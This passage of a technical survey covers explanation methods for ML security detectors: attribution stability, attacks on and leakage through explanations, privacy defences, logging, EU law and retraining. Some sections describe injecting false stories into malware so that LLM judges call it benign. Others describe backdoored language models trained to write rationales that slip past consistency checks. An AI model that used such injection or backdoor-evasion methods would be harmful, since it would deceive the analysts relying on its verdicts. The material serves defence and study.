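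| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 0.116 | 0.170 |
| Windows malware families | 0.192 | 0.229 |
| Network intrusion | 0.419 | 0.532 |
| Phishing websites | 0.559 | 0.771 |
| Network attacks | 0.560 | 0.586 |

The PDF data have 135 features, so two random lists of ten would overlap by about 0.07 on average. LIME did only slightly better. An analyst who opened the same PDF alert twice could see two almost entirely different lists of reasons.

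Shreekumar and colleagues propose a detector called XSEC, which compares parts of each item with learned typical examples (prototypes) and derives the explanation from the same calculation. It scored 1.0 in this test, but so did integrated gradients and every other method without a random step. A perfect score means only that the same model gives the same explanation for the same input, so it offers no protection if an attacker has changed the model or the input. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes how to train disguising and red-herring backdoors into prototype-based models, so building the explanation into the model does not by itself make it safe.

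Running an explainer several times with different random seeds can help separate faulty explanations from falsified ones. Random errors vary between runs and shrink when averaged, whereas the effect of a tampered model persists. But unintentional errors can also persist, as when an explainer always attributes the verdict to only one of two features that carry the same information. Operators therefore usually need other evidence to prove an attack, such as a model file that differs from the approved version, an unexplained edit to the comparison sample, or a series of near-identical submissions whose explanations change while the verdict stays the same.

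### Checking an attribution

Analysts can check an explanation against a second explanation method, since an attack designed for one method may not work on another. In an image example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, the attacker changed one method's explanation, but an average over alternative methods was harder to change.

However, explanation methods often disagree even without tampering. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations on four intrusion datasets. The average rank correlation between pairs of set-ups was only 0.26 to 0.31. Some of those pairs also used different detectors, but LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 on one dataset even when they explained the same neural network. An alarm for every disagreement would therefore go off constantly. Agreement can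 also mislead, because two methods that share a corrupted comparison sample may make the same mistake.

A removal test checks an explanation against the detector's behaviour by replacing the features that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the two-feature example, the gradient assigns all the importance to x₁ for the original file. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score only from 0.81 to 0.80, so the alert remains and the explanation fails the test. It would have failed before any attack, too, so the test can show that an explanation is wrong but not whether an attacker caused the error.

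Removal tests also create artificial items. Replacing one feature at a time can easily produce an impossible network connection, such as one that uses UDP but still has flags that exist only in TCP. A model that detects LIME's samples might also detect these items and apply the innocent rule to them.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore make explanation methods follow domain rules. For example, a connection that does not use TCP has no TCP flags, and no connection's largest packet can be smaller than its average packet. Their version of LIME repairs each artificial connection before the detector scores it. They prove that if all of an explainer's queries obey the rules, any two models that give the same answers on rule-abiding inputs will get the same explanation. A supplier could then no longer hide a biased rule by making the detector behave differently on impossible connections.

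The rules substantially changed ordinary explanations. In six of twelve comparisons, standard LIME returned exactly the same top features on every run. With the rules, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. The apparent stability had depended on how LIME generated its samples. In five of the twelve comparisons, the rules also reversed the result of a removal test that checked whether higher-ranked features had more effect on the score. The new version both changed the sampling and added repairs, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

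The audit has several gaps:

- An artificial connection can obey every rule and still look nothing like real traffic, which leaves a dishonest model something to recognise.
- The repairs apply to LIME and KernelSHAP. The versions for trees and neural networks change the comparison data or reference point, but do not check every internal step.
- El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested attacks on the verdict, and leave attacks on the explanation to future work.

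Even against attacks on the verdict, the new version of LIME ranked an altered feature first only 15% of the time, up from 6%. Each explanation took about 1.7 seconds, so explaining the 1,949 daily alerts in the million-file example would take 55 minutes, and explaining every file would take nearly 20 days.

### Detectors that write their own reasons

A language model's written explanation may not match what caused its verdict, and an attacker can influence both the explanation and the verdict by putting text in the item the model examines.

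In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that judge Windows programs from extracted facts such as imported functions and text strings. Without changing the malware's code, they added text that presented it as a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious functions. The table covers the 35 samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had called malicious before the text was added.

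| Model | Called benign | Given any verdict milder than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 |

The last column overstates the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because the researchers chose the samples by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files "suspicious" both before and after the change, and at least some of those are probably among its 25. On the ten files it still called malicious, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower confidence could move an alert down an analyst's queue, but a log of verdicts alone would not show the drop.

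Ordering the model to ignore its instructions is a cruder attack than giving it a false story, and it has worked less well. A false story is harder to reject because it looks like evidence. Choi and colleagues found that such orders changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign. They also cite a 2025 case in which the security company Check Point found similar orders in a real malware sample called Skynet. The model detected the orders and did not follow them.

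Such a story can mislead the model without falsifying its explanation in the strict sense. If the story leads the model to call a file benign and the rationale repeats the story, the rationale may accurately describe the decision but still be wrong about the file. A test of whether the rationale matches the model's reasoning would therefore miss the attack. Choi and colleagues described the models' written reasons but did not measure how the attack changed them or whether it misled analysts.

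Telling the model to distrust the file's claims about itself helps only partly. This prompt cut Gemini's benign verdicts from 29 of the 35 samples to 15. The main test sets contained only malware, so they do not show whether the stricter prompt would cause more false alarms. Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software verify claims before the model sees them, for example by checking the digital signature, and label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, but they tested only the prompt. Checking identity would not help with the remote-support tool that ransomware gangs adopt, because its signature and product name are genuine.

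An attacker may also rewrite the rationale after the model has produced it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) includes this among the ways attackers use persuasive explanations to make people accept wrong answers. The operator can detect the change by comparing the text on the analyst's screen with a copy saved directly from the model.

### Checking a written reason

Backdoored language models sometimes give themselves away in their rationales. In *When Backdoors Speak* (2024), GPT-4o distinguished explanations of poisoned inputs from explanations of clean ones with 97.5% accuracy. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use a simpler check that asks whether the rationale draws on the input:

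drift = 1 − max(share of the rationale's content words found in the input, similarity to the closest clause).

If eight of a rationale's ten content words appear in a message and the similarity is 0.6, the drift is 0.2. If only one word appears and the similarity is 0.05, the drift is 0.9. The operator uses 256 clean examples to set a threshold for each verdict.

Liu and Zou tested the check on two language models with ordinary backdoors, which are trained to change the verdict but not to make the rationale match it. On toxic comments, the closest of their datasets to a security task, fewer than 2% of the attacks got through, and the check wrongly rejected 2.5% to 3.7% of clean comments. But half of the attacks got through in one case, a news classifier with a trigger that blended into the text.

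The researchers then trained backdoored models to write rationales that used words from the input. They added a second check that asks the model to quote its evidence, then classify the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. The table gives the share of attacks on news articles that still passed, across four types of trigger.

| Check | At 10% false positives | At 20% false positives |
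|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 69–92% | 46–86% |
| Both checks | 46–63% | 43–51% |

The second check helped, but about half of the attacks still passed. At a 10% false positive rate, a service with a million prompts a day would also have to review about 100,000 harmless ones. Part of the problem is that the backdoored model evaluates its own evidence, and the passage it quotes may contain the trigger. A separate, trusted model could evaluate the quotes instead, at extra cost, but it would also be processing text the attacker wrote.

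## Limiting and recording who receives explanations

An operator can decide who sees an explanation, how much detail it contains and how long anyone keeps a copy. These choices close some of the five routes by which explanations reach attackers, but no single choice closes all five.

### Controls for each route

| Route | Main controls | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns the explanation | Identity checks, access tiers, coarse reasons | Whatever callers can work out from verdicts |
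| The attacker derives it | Verdicts instead of scores, limits on who can submit items, detection of probing | Surrogates trained on other data |
| A stored report leaks | Encryption, few readers, short retention, access logs | Copies that legitimate recipients pass on |
| An insider has privileged access | Separate permissions for the model, its training data and its explanations | Staff who need all three |
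| The operator publishes an explanation of the whole model | Attack tests before release | Everything, once it is public |

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all five routes, so an operator first has to find out which routes exist in its own service. For example, a detector that runs inside one company may return nothing to outsiders, but its case files may hold thousands of explanations.

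The detector in the million-file example raises 1,949 alerts a day. If the operator keeps an explanation of each for a year, a thief could take about 711,000 explanations. A 30-day limit reduces that to about 58,000. The shorter limit mainly protects the people and companies described in the explanations. It does less to keep the detector secret, because a handful of explanations can be enough to copy a simple detector. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted message, but it doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with an analyst's password.

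An explanation of the whole model needs review before publication. For the toy detector, the rule "packed, unsigned and at least seven sensitive imports" reproduces every verdict. Reviewers should therefore try to evade the detector using only the explanation, and should also test what the explanation reveals about the training data. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and others in which a simple surrogate revealed more about which examples were in the training set than the original model did.

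### One alert, three readers

Access tiers give different readers different amounts of detail. Suppose the toy detector flags a packed, unsigned email attachment with eight sensitive imports.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Internal analyst | Score 0.90 = 0.19 (base) + 0.27 (packed) + 0.30 (imports) + 0.14 (no signature) |
| Customer who received the file | "Blocked: hidden code, sensitive functions, unverified publisher" |
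| Anonymous sender | Nothing |

The analyst can check each reason against the file and see that no single reason accounts for the alert. Someone who steals the analyst's account learns a good deal, but less than they would from explanations of files they chose themselves. Every file that the toy detector flags is packed and unsigned, so two alerts never differ in those features, and subtraction reveals only the weight of an import. Explaining only alerts is therefore a useful restriction, but a weaker one for real detectors, whose alerts vary in many more features.

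The customer can ask the publisher for a signed copy or request a review. A dishonest customer learns which kinds of feature to work on, but not their weights or the threshold. However, if the message named only the largest contribution, a file with seven imports would get "hidden code" (0.27, against 0.25 for "sensitive functions") and a file with eight would get "sensitive functions" (0.30 against 0.27). The customer could learn from this switch where the two contributions are about equal. Listing every substantial reason in a fixed order avoids this, because all four files that the toy detector flags then get the same message.

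An anonymous sender has no established claim to an explanation of why a message was blocked, and the operator cannot tell an honest sender from a malware author. But if the sender hears nothing, an honest supplier may never find out that an invoice failed to arrive. A notice to the recipient lets the customer release the message without telling the sender anything. The operator also has to remove internal details from any message that leaves its systems, because Proofpoint's scores reached outsiders in the headers of returned emails.

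### Why switching explanations off is not enough

An attacker who can submit files to the toy detector can build counterfactual explanations from its verdicts, even if the operator never issues any. The original file raises an alert. The attacker then submits three altered versions, one unpacked, one with a valid signature, and one with only six sensitive imports. All three pass, so each shows the attacker a change that avoids the alert.

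Scores also reveal the weights, as described earlier, and rounding them helps only a little. If the service rounds to one decimal place, it may hide the 0.05 change from adding one import. But a packed, unsigned file scores 0.5 with no imports and 1.0 with ten, and dividing the difference by ten gives the weight of each import to within 0.01.

Withholding explanations still helps because it makes the attacker send more queries, which stateful detection is more likely to notice. Oksuz and colleagues describe image experiments by Yan and others in which attackers who derived their own explanations kept part of the advantage that official ones gave. An operator that switches explanations off should therefore measure how many queries an attack now needs and protect the verdicts and scores as well.

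Protecting only a model's confidence scores can leave it open to membership inference through its explanations. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds noise to the scores but doesn't change the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using those explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885.

### Adding noise to explanations

Instead of returning full explanations or none, an operator can return altered attributions. This protects against a particular attack only if the alteration removes the information that the attack needs, and small random-looking changes often don't remove it. In an extraction study by Yan and others, which Oksuz and colleagues summarise, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and by 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

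An attacker can also average out noise that the service draws afresh for each answer. If the noise added to packing's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.10, one answer gives only a rough estimate of the true value of 0.27, but the average of 100 answers has a standard error of only 0.01. The service can return the same noisy answer whenever the same features recur, but the attacker can then vary a feature that hardly matters to get new noise.

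Differential privacy gives noise a formal guarantee. In its local form, a random mechanism A has a privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output o,

Pr[A(x) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) = o].

With a budget of 1.2, no output can be more than 3.3 times as likely for one input as for another. A smaller budget requires more noise.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, apply this idea to a cloud malware detector that returns SHAP values. Their attacker adds up the values from many queries to plan a backdoor trigger, as in the poisoning attack described earlier. The defence randomly swaps some of the k most important features with some of the τ features ranked just below them. Each top feature keeps its place with probability

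p = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1),

where β depends on the privacy budget. With ten features in each group and β = 3, p is 0.69, so about three of the top ten would move. With β = 1, about eight would. The method prefers swaps that do little harm to the explanation's accuracy, then makes the smallest changes to each file's SHAP values that fit the new order. If the operator keeps the same swaps for all queries, averaging does not undo them. Oksuz and colleagues note that nobody has validated XRand against extraction or membership inference, and it offers no protection if the attacker computes SHAP values on a surrogate.

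Defences against membership inference have produced larger measured gains. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image collections. They capped extreme attributions, masked parts of the explanation and added noise scaled to the method's sensitivity. These changes cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' utility by at most 3.3% on average. Their attack found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work, so a defence that looks adequate against one attack may fail against a stronger one. The experiments did not cover security data or model copying.

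Choosing what to protect matters as much as choosing how much noise to add. Differentially private training limits what a model reveals about any one training record, and an explanation computed only from that model cannot weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover new payments explained after training, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attacks that infer sex, race or age group from explanations, using four datasets about people. Private training reduced the attack's success in only 44% of cases, and replacing the training data with synthetic records did so in 48%. Adding noise to the finished explanations worked far more consistently. It reduced success by up to 49.47%, and the attack improved slightly in only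 9 of 128 tests.

### A test on fraud data

Gul and Homayounvala's August 2026 dissertation, *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, brings these methods closer to a working detector. They simulated three banks using federated learning, where each bank trains a model on its own records and shares the model instead of the data. They capped the size of each SHAP explanation, added noise with a budget of 1.2 and measured how often an attacker could tell whether a payment was in the training set. For comparison, they also added noise to the model itself.

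| Set-up | Attack accuracy | AUPRC | Top-ten features kept | Rank correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central model | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Federated, no noise | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% | 0.980 |
| Federated, noise on SHAP values | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% | 0.793 |
| Federated, noise on the model | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% | 0.762 |

The results are good evidence against adding noise to the trained trees, which left the detector no better than chance on this balanced test. They are much weaker evidence on whether adding noise to SHAP values helps, because most of the fall in attack accuracy came from the switch to federated learning, before the researchers added any noise. The attacker classified 1,200 explanations, and guessing on that many would usually score between 47.2% and 52.8%. The attack on the federated model was already within that range without noise.

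The loss of detail may also be worse than the table suggests. Exactly eight of the top ten features survived, which looks like a result for the overall ranking of features, but an analyst reads one explanation at a time. If the noise scale was the cap divided by the budget (0.8/1.2), the average error on each of the 40 features would be 0.67, while the cap would limit each contribution to 0.8. A single explanation would then be mostly noise, even if averages over thousands of payments remained accurate.

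The attacker was a worst case in one respect, because it trained on the model's own explanations with correct membership labels. But Gul and Homayounvala did not test an attacker that adapts to the noise. They used 10,000 payments, half of them fraudulent, from a set of about 590,000, and report a single random run. An earlier version of the experiment gave attack accuracies from about 20% to 52%.

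### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct what a caller could have learned. For each explanation request, it should record:

- The caller, including the account, the organisation behind it and whether the item concerns the caller or somebody else.
- The item, as a fingerprint that allows comparison without keeping another copy.
- The detail released, such as the type of explanation, the number of features, any rounding or noise, and the detector's version.
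- The item's similarity to earlier requests from all accounts.

The log should not contain the explanations themselves, or it becomes another store of reports to protect.

Recording the level of detail matters because some requests reveal far more than others. One attribution for a detector with 2,381 features contains 2,381 numbers, while a verdict is one of two answers. A limit of 100 requests a day may slow an attacker who sees only verdicts, but it would not stop someone who needs two SHAP explanations to copy a linear detector. An attack that needs a few hundred counterfactuals would take several days from one account, or an afternoon from several. It would be more sensible to give each organisation an allowance based on the detail released, with full attributions using up far more of it than broad reasons.

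Similarity between submitted items can reveal someone who resubmits an item to average away noise or tests small changes near the threshold. It is poor at detecting attackers who learn most from varied items. For example, the two very different files needed to copy a linear detector would look less suspicious than two builds of the same benign program.

Operators have little evidence about how well such monitoring catches people who harvest explanations. Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence for query budgets and auditing as partial or indirect, and list access control and retention limits as proposals. The published tests of stateful detection described earlier used attacks that relied on verdicts and scores. An operator can gather some of the missing evidence by having its own testers copy the detector through ordinary customer accounts and checking whether anyone reading the log notices.

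### What analysts gain

Restricting outsiders' access to explanations does not hinder analysts, but noise or missing detail in the explanations analysts see might. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. The combined style showed a confidence bar and let the reader open a written rationale.

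| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for security because the combined style did at least as well in this test without routinely showing where the verdict would change. However, novices tended to trust written rationales too readily. Rajhans recommends starting junior analysts with a rationale and giving senior analysts access to the raw feature contributions, which fits well with access tiers. Another recommendation is to record which explanations an analyst opened before acting. If an explanation later turns out to be false, the operator could find the decisions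 that may have depended on it.

Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study did not measure how much better they did than with a bare alert. The sample was small, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) credits Mahbooba and others with showing that rule-based explanations raised analysts' validation of alerts from 61% to 94%. The 2026 paper gives no details of the task, and analysts who validate more alerts are not necessarily right more often.

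Experts have been less impressed by lists of features. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, showed several methods' explanations to four specialists. The malware specialist wanted an explanation in words and examples of files in which a feature had mattered. All four said that current methods did not explain enough for real work. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies explanations that do not match security concepts and poor integration into analysts' tools as persistent barriers. An explanation such as "The program hides its code" may therefore be more useful to an analyst, and safer to share, than a feature's contribution of 0.27.

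### Legal rights to an explanation

Some people outside the company have a legal right to some information about automated decisions that affect them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions and, in many of the cases where it allows them, lets the person contest the result and ask for human intervention.

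In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person assessed must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court held that a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which is one of the most useful kinds for an attacker. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

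Most malware alerts probably fall outside these rules. They concern files, and the GDPR protects natural persons, so a software company has no rights under it. A bank that automatically closes a customer's account is much more likely to be covered. Adding an analyst does not necessarily change this, because in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict the rights for purposes such as preventing crime, but a bank cannot create that exemption for itself.

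Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, unless other EU law already gives the person that right or a lawful exception applies.

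Few security detectors meet those conditions. Ordinary spam and malware filters are not on the high-risk list, and the list's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 also excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure. A tool that monitors employees for signs of data theft could be covered if the employer also uses it to evaluate their behaviour at work.

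Where a right to an explanation applies, it belongs to the person the decision concerns. A bank should therefore confirm that the person asking is the customer before explaining why it closed an account, since the request could come from the thief whose payments triggered the closure.

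## Responding to an alarm and updating the detector

An alarm rarely shows what caused it. The number of alerts can fall because malware has changed, attackers were less active that week, or one customer's traffic has stopped arriving. Retraining on recent files, the usual remedy for drift, would not fix a broken data feed and could make poisoning worse, so it helps to compare several signals before retraining.

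### Reading the signals together

The patterns below follow from how each problem works, not from tests on a live detector. "Similar queries" means the near-duplicates that stateful detection finds.

| Cause | Input distances | Scores | Attributions | Similar queries | Explanation requests | Audited recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | Often large | May shift | May shift | May rise after a software release | Normal | Usually steady |
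| New attack types | Usually tiny | Slightly fewer alerts | Small shift, if any | Normal | Normal | Falls |
| Probing | Tiny | Fall within one series of files | Tiny shift | Usually rise | May rise | Steady until evasion starts |
| Poisoning | Small | Normal until the attacker uses the trigger | May shift after retraining | May rise | Normal | Falls once the attacker uses the trigger |
| Falsified explanations | None or small | Steady | Shift, or stay falsely steady | May rise | May rise | Steady |
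| Broken data feed | Large and sudden | Sudden shift | Sudden shift | May rise | Normal | Often falls |

Several of these patterns are ambiguous. A software release and a broken feed can both change many inputs overnight. To tell them apart, the operator can extract the features again from a few hundred stored files. If the results differ from the stored features, the fault is in the operator's own systems. (A feed that fills missing fields with zeros can also make unrelated files look like near-duplicates.)

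New malware and a poisoned update both lower recall. Running the missed files through the previous version of the detector helps tell the two causes apart. If that version catches the files, the update caused the misses, though the fault could be an accidental training mistake rather than poisoning. If it misses them too, the malware has probably changed.

Attributions can vary because somebody has tampered with them or because the explanation method uses random samples. Some attacks, such as an evasion that the attacker perfected on a surrogate model, leave every column normal except the last.

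### A fall of 150 alerts

Suppose the operator in the million-file example compares, every week, the files that score above 0.60, and one Monday the alarm goes off. Last week 8.2% of these files scored above the alert threshold of 0.80, down from the usual 8.9%, and alerts have fallen from 1,949 a day to 1,799. The input distances are normal. The analysts' case records show about 999 false alerts a day, as before, but 800 true ones instead of 950.

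Recall may therefore have fallen from 95% to 80%, but the records would look the same if recall had stayed at 95% and attackers had sent 842 harmful files a day instead of 1,000.

The operator first saves the evidence, because some of it will soon be deleted. A system that looks for similar queries may clear its memory every day or two, and stored explanations may be kept for only 30 days. The saved copy should include the files, their features and scores, the query and explanation logs, the model, the threshold and the comparison sample used for attributions.

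The operator checks the data feed next, because this is quick and a fault there would undermine everything else. The operator rescores 1,000 stored files and gets the same scores as in the spring. Every customer is sending the usual volume, so the missing alerts are not due to a heavily attacked customer disconnecting.

Analysts then label a targeted sample of 5,000 unflagged files, half of them from just below the threshold, as in the audit described earlier. They find 20 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere. From this they estimate about 160 misses a day (range 95 to 225) and recall of 83% (78% to 89%). If attackers had simply sent fewer files, the analysts would have expected about four misses in the sample. True recall in this example is 80%, because another 40 misses a day have much lower scores and the audit would seldom find one.

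Of the 20 misses, 15 are new builds of one known malware family, which corresponds to about 120 missed files a day. The previous version of the detector misses them too, so a poisoned update is unlikely. The query log shows that one account submitted 40 similar builds over nine days and requested explanations for six of them. Over that period, the builds' scores fell from 0.94 to 0.77. A small software company trying to clear a false alarm could produce the same pattern of queries, but the last build shares most of its code with the missed malware, so the incident was probing that led to evasion.

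The operator can stop giving this account scores and explanations, but the malware is already in circulation. Catching it requires changing the detector, preferably starting with the changes that are quickest to reverse.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold takes effect immediately, but it also flags any harmless files that score between the new threshold and the current one. In the example, about 20,000 harmless files score between 0.60 and 0.80, and the table is based on the assumption that they become rarer towards the top of that range.

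| Threshold | Harmful files flagged | Recall | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Extra false alerts per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | 80% | 999 | 44.5% | – |
| 0.75 | 860 | 86% | 2,999 | 22.3% | 33 |
| 0.70 | 920 | 92% | 6,999 | 11.6% | 50 |
| 0.60 | 960 | 96% | 20,959 | 4.4% | 125 |

A threshold of 0.70 would recover most of the lost recall, but it would also give analysts 6,000 more false alerts a day, which would take 500 hours to review at five minutes each. The operator might accept that for a day, or use the lower threshold only for a small group of files, such as attachments from unknown senders. No threshold in the table catches the 40 misses that score below 0.60.

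### Adding a rule

A rule that matches the family's behaviour causes far fewer false alerts, provided that harmless programs do not behave the same way. It is hard to judge by intuition whether they do. Saul and colleagues used a language model to turn suspicious behaviour into detection rules. One candidate rule flagged programs that change the computer's internet proxy settings, and matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files, or 2.3%. At that rate, the million-file example would produce about 22,500 false alerts a day.

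The researchers therefore tested every rule before using it. A rule had to run without syntax errors, match the malware it came from and match no harmless file in the first month of data. It also had to finish within five minutes and fail on fewer than 10% of files. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed.

A rule that matches none of 7,006 harmless files could still, at 95% confidence, have a false positive rate as high as 0.043%, or about 430 false alerts a day in the example. False positives from different rules also add up. Without the language model, the surviving rules together flagged an average of 1.6% of harmless files over all months. Having the model decide cases that matched only a few groups of rules cut this to 0.24%.

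An operator can test a new rule more thoroughly by running it silently on a day's traffic. If it matches 130 of a million files, analysts can check all 130 before the rule blocks anything.

### Retraining with few labels

Retraining takes longer, but it can improve detection of many families at once. In Saul and colleagues' tests, monthly updates raised a decision-tree detector's average recall from 93.6% to 95.8% and lowered its false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.08%. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that retraining only after drift alarms can keep most of the benefit of constant retraining. Each update still requires labelled files, and experts can label only a small share of new ones.

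In active learning, the operator uses the current detector to choose the files that experts should label. Minnei and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing them in their March 2026 study, including these:

- Random sampling ignores the scores.
- Entropy sampling takes the files about which the detector is least certain, with scores near 0.5.
- CoreSet takes files whose features differ most from those already selected.
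- BADGE looks for files that are both uncertain and different from each other.

BADGE represents each file by a vector,

ψ(x) = [f(x) − ŷ(x)] × x,

where x is the file's list of features, f(x) is its score and ŷ(x) is the detector's verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, a file that scores 0.55 has its features multiplied by −0.45, and one that scores 0.99 has them multiplied by −0.01. Confidently classified files therefore end up close to zero. BADGE favours vectors that are far apart, so the experts receive doubtful files of many kinds.

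The researchers tested the current detector on each new batch, labelled 1% to 10% of it, and retrained the detector before the next batch. Each batch covered one month of Windows files or three months of Android apps. The table gives average recall (%) for random forests at a 1% false positive rate.

| Files labelled for retraining | Windows, 1% labelled | Windows, 10% labelled | Android, 1% labelled | Android, 10% labelled |
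|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.0 | 79.0 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| Entropy | 59.4 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 79.3 |
| CoreSet | 55.7 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| BADGE | 69.0 | 84.8 | 74.4 | 80.6 |

For comparison, recall without retraining was 56.6% on Windows and 71.9% on Android. Retraining with every file labelled raised it to 86.7% and 83.1%, respectively. Labelling a well-chosen tenth of the files therefore gave nearly the full benefit. For a linear detector on Android, BADGE with 10% of the labels did slightly better than full labelling, at 83.5% compared with 82.2%.

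A 1% budget was much less reliable. BADGE closed about two-fifths of the gap on Windows and less than a quarter on Android, while CoreSet did worse on both than no retraining. Minnei and colleagues attribute such losses to small, unrepresentative batches. On Windows, random sampling beat entropy sampling by almost eight points at this budget. The operator can also use the labels from random sampling to estimate recall.

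These percentages are hard to apply to live traffic. In the million-file example, 10% would be 100,000 files a day, but the average company can handle only 80, according to an estimate cited earlier. The study's batches were much smaller. If its 1.5 million Windows files were spread evenly over two years, 10% would be about 200 a day. It is unclear whether the share or the number of labelled files matters more.

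About half of the Windows files were malware, which also made random sampling look better than it would in practice. A random 10,000 files from the million-file example would contain only about ten harmful ones. The experiment also had no label delay, since it provided correct labels before the next batch.

Minnei and colleagues' stability score measures how many features keep their association with malware or harmless software. Its correlation with F1 was 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. Calculating the score requires labels, so it is more useful for diagnosing a decline than for raising an early alarm.

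### Letting the detector label files

A cheaper option is to let the detector label the files it is confident about. These pseudo-labels follow a simple rule:

label = malicious if f(x) ≥ γ⁺, harmless if f(x) ≤ γ⁻, and none otherwise.

The operator chooses the limits γ⁺ and γ⁻, then retrains the detector on its own verdicts. In the March 2026 study, this was generally worse than not retraining. Recall on Windows fell from 56.6% to 52.1% when the detector used the simpler of two methods to label 10% of each batch, and to 48.1% when it labelled 80%.

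The million-file example shows how errors can reinforce themselves. About 850,000 files a day score below 0.20. Suppose 30 of them belong to a new malware family, and the operator lets the detector label the whole group as harmless. More than 99.99% of the labels are correct, but the detector learns to treat the new family as harmless. Related files that used to score 0.30 may score 0.15 after retraining, and the detector would then mislabel those too in the next round.

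Pseudo-labels worked better after experts had labelled a few files. Minnei and colleagues first retrained the detector on the expert labels, then used it to pseudo-label more files and retrained it again. The best combinations were 1% expert labels with 20% pseudo-labels on Android, and 2% expert labels with 10% pseudo-labels on Windows. Both did better overall than the expert labels alone, but the advantage faded as experts labelled more files. The researchers selected these combinations by their test results, so an operator who had to choose in advance might gain less.

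### Keeping poisoned files out of an update

Attackers wrote some of the files in every update, and choosing files near the threshold can increase the attackers' influence. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 harmless programs that contain a hidden trigger and score just below the threshold. They make up 0.1% of a day's traffic but nearly 5% of the files near the threshold, and so nearly 5% of a random sample from that group. Experts correctly label them as harmless, and the explanation-guided poisoning attack described earlier relies on those labels. With pseudo-labels, no expert would look at the files. Minnei and colleagues did not test their methods on planted files.

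An operator can limit how many training files come from one source. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 1,500 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000 were enough to make the detector miss more than half of the malware with the trigger. A limit of 50 files per source would force the attacker to use at least 30 sources. An attacker may be able to open many accounts easily, so the limit should also cover groups of near-duplicate files from different accounts.

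Before release, the operator should run the new version on a fixed test set that experts have checked and that never enters training. With 10,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, the test would measure a recall of 95% to within about 0.4 percentage points and a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about 0.02 points. The fixed set goes out of date, so the operator also needs a recent one. Neither set is likely to reveal a backdoor if none of its files contain the trigger.

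In parallel running, the new version scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Analysts can concentrate on files where the two disagree. If the old version raises 1,799 alerts in a day, the new one raises 2,100, and 1,500 are the same, analysts can focus on the 299 that only the old version raised and the 600 that only the new one raised.

| Alerts raised by | Harmful | Harmless |
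|---|---|---|
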